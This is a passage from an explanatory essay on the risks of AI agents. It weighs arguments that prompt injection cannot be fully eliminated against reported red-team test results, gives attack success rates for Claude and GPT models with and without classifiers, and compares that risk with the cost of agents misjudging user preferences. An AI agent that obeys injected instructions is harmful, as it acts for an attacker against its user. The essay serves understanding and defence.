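David C argues that prompt injection may never be largely eliminated, as SQL injection has been, because language models don't separate data from instructions. He calls them "inherently confusable" and advises against using one where the deployer can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine their attacks and the failures may reveal them early. Fox News reports that OpenAI made a similar admission the same month, comparing prompt injection to scams, which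 people can reduce but not eliminate. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise avoiding agentic browsers for now because of the same weakness.

Anthropic has since expressed more confidence. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, as saying in mid-2026 that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". The company then published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. With the classifier off, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review and 19.03% with full access, though OpenAI has since updated that review.

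The testers had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how well the new defences would work against attacks adapted to them. Published defences have failed against adapted attacks before. Anthropic writes that the classifier doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. David C is talking about a guarantee against attacks, and Wu about how often known attacks succeed. That rate can fall a long way without anyone finding a guarantee. CaMeL comes closer to one, but only by restricting what the agent can do, and it protects against injected commands, not false information.

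Nobody has made an equally strong case that the elicitation problem is permanent. Agents can already learn a fair amount from a few informative choices, and one design did better than its rivals while asking far fewer questions. But no improvement in the model can recover a preference that the user hasn't formed yet. Growing use doesn't prove that the problem is solved, because people also adopt tools whose failures they don't notice, as happened with the colleagues who had the weaker bargaining agent.

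An agent can be worth using before either problem is solved. Suppose an attack takes over one booking in 1,000 and steals the full $1,700 allowed by the cap. The average loss is $1.70 per booking, far less than the $56 the user expects to lose when her agent is 60% sure of her *w* and books without asking. For an agent like this, better elicitation would save more money than better security. The comparison changes if the agent can also read her medical records or send email in her name, because no cap limits that harm.
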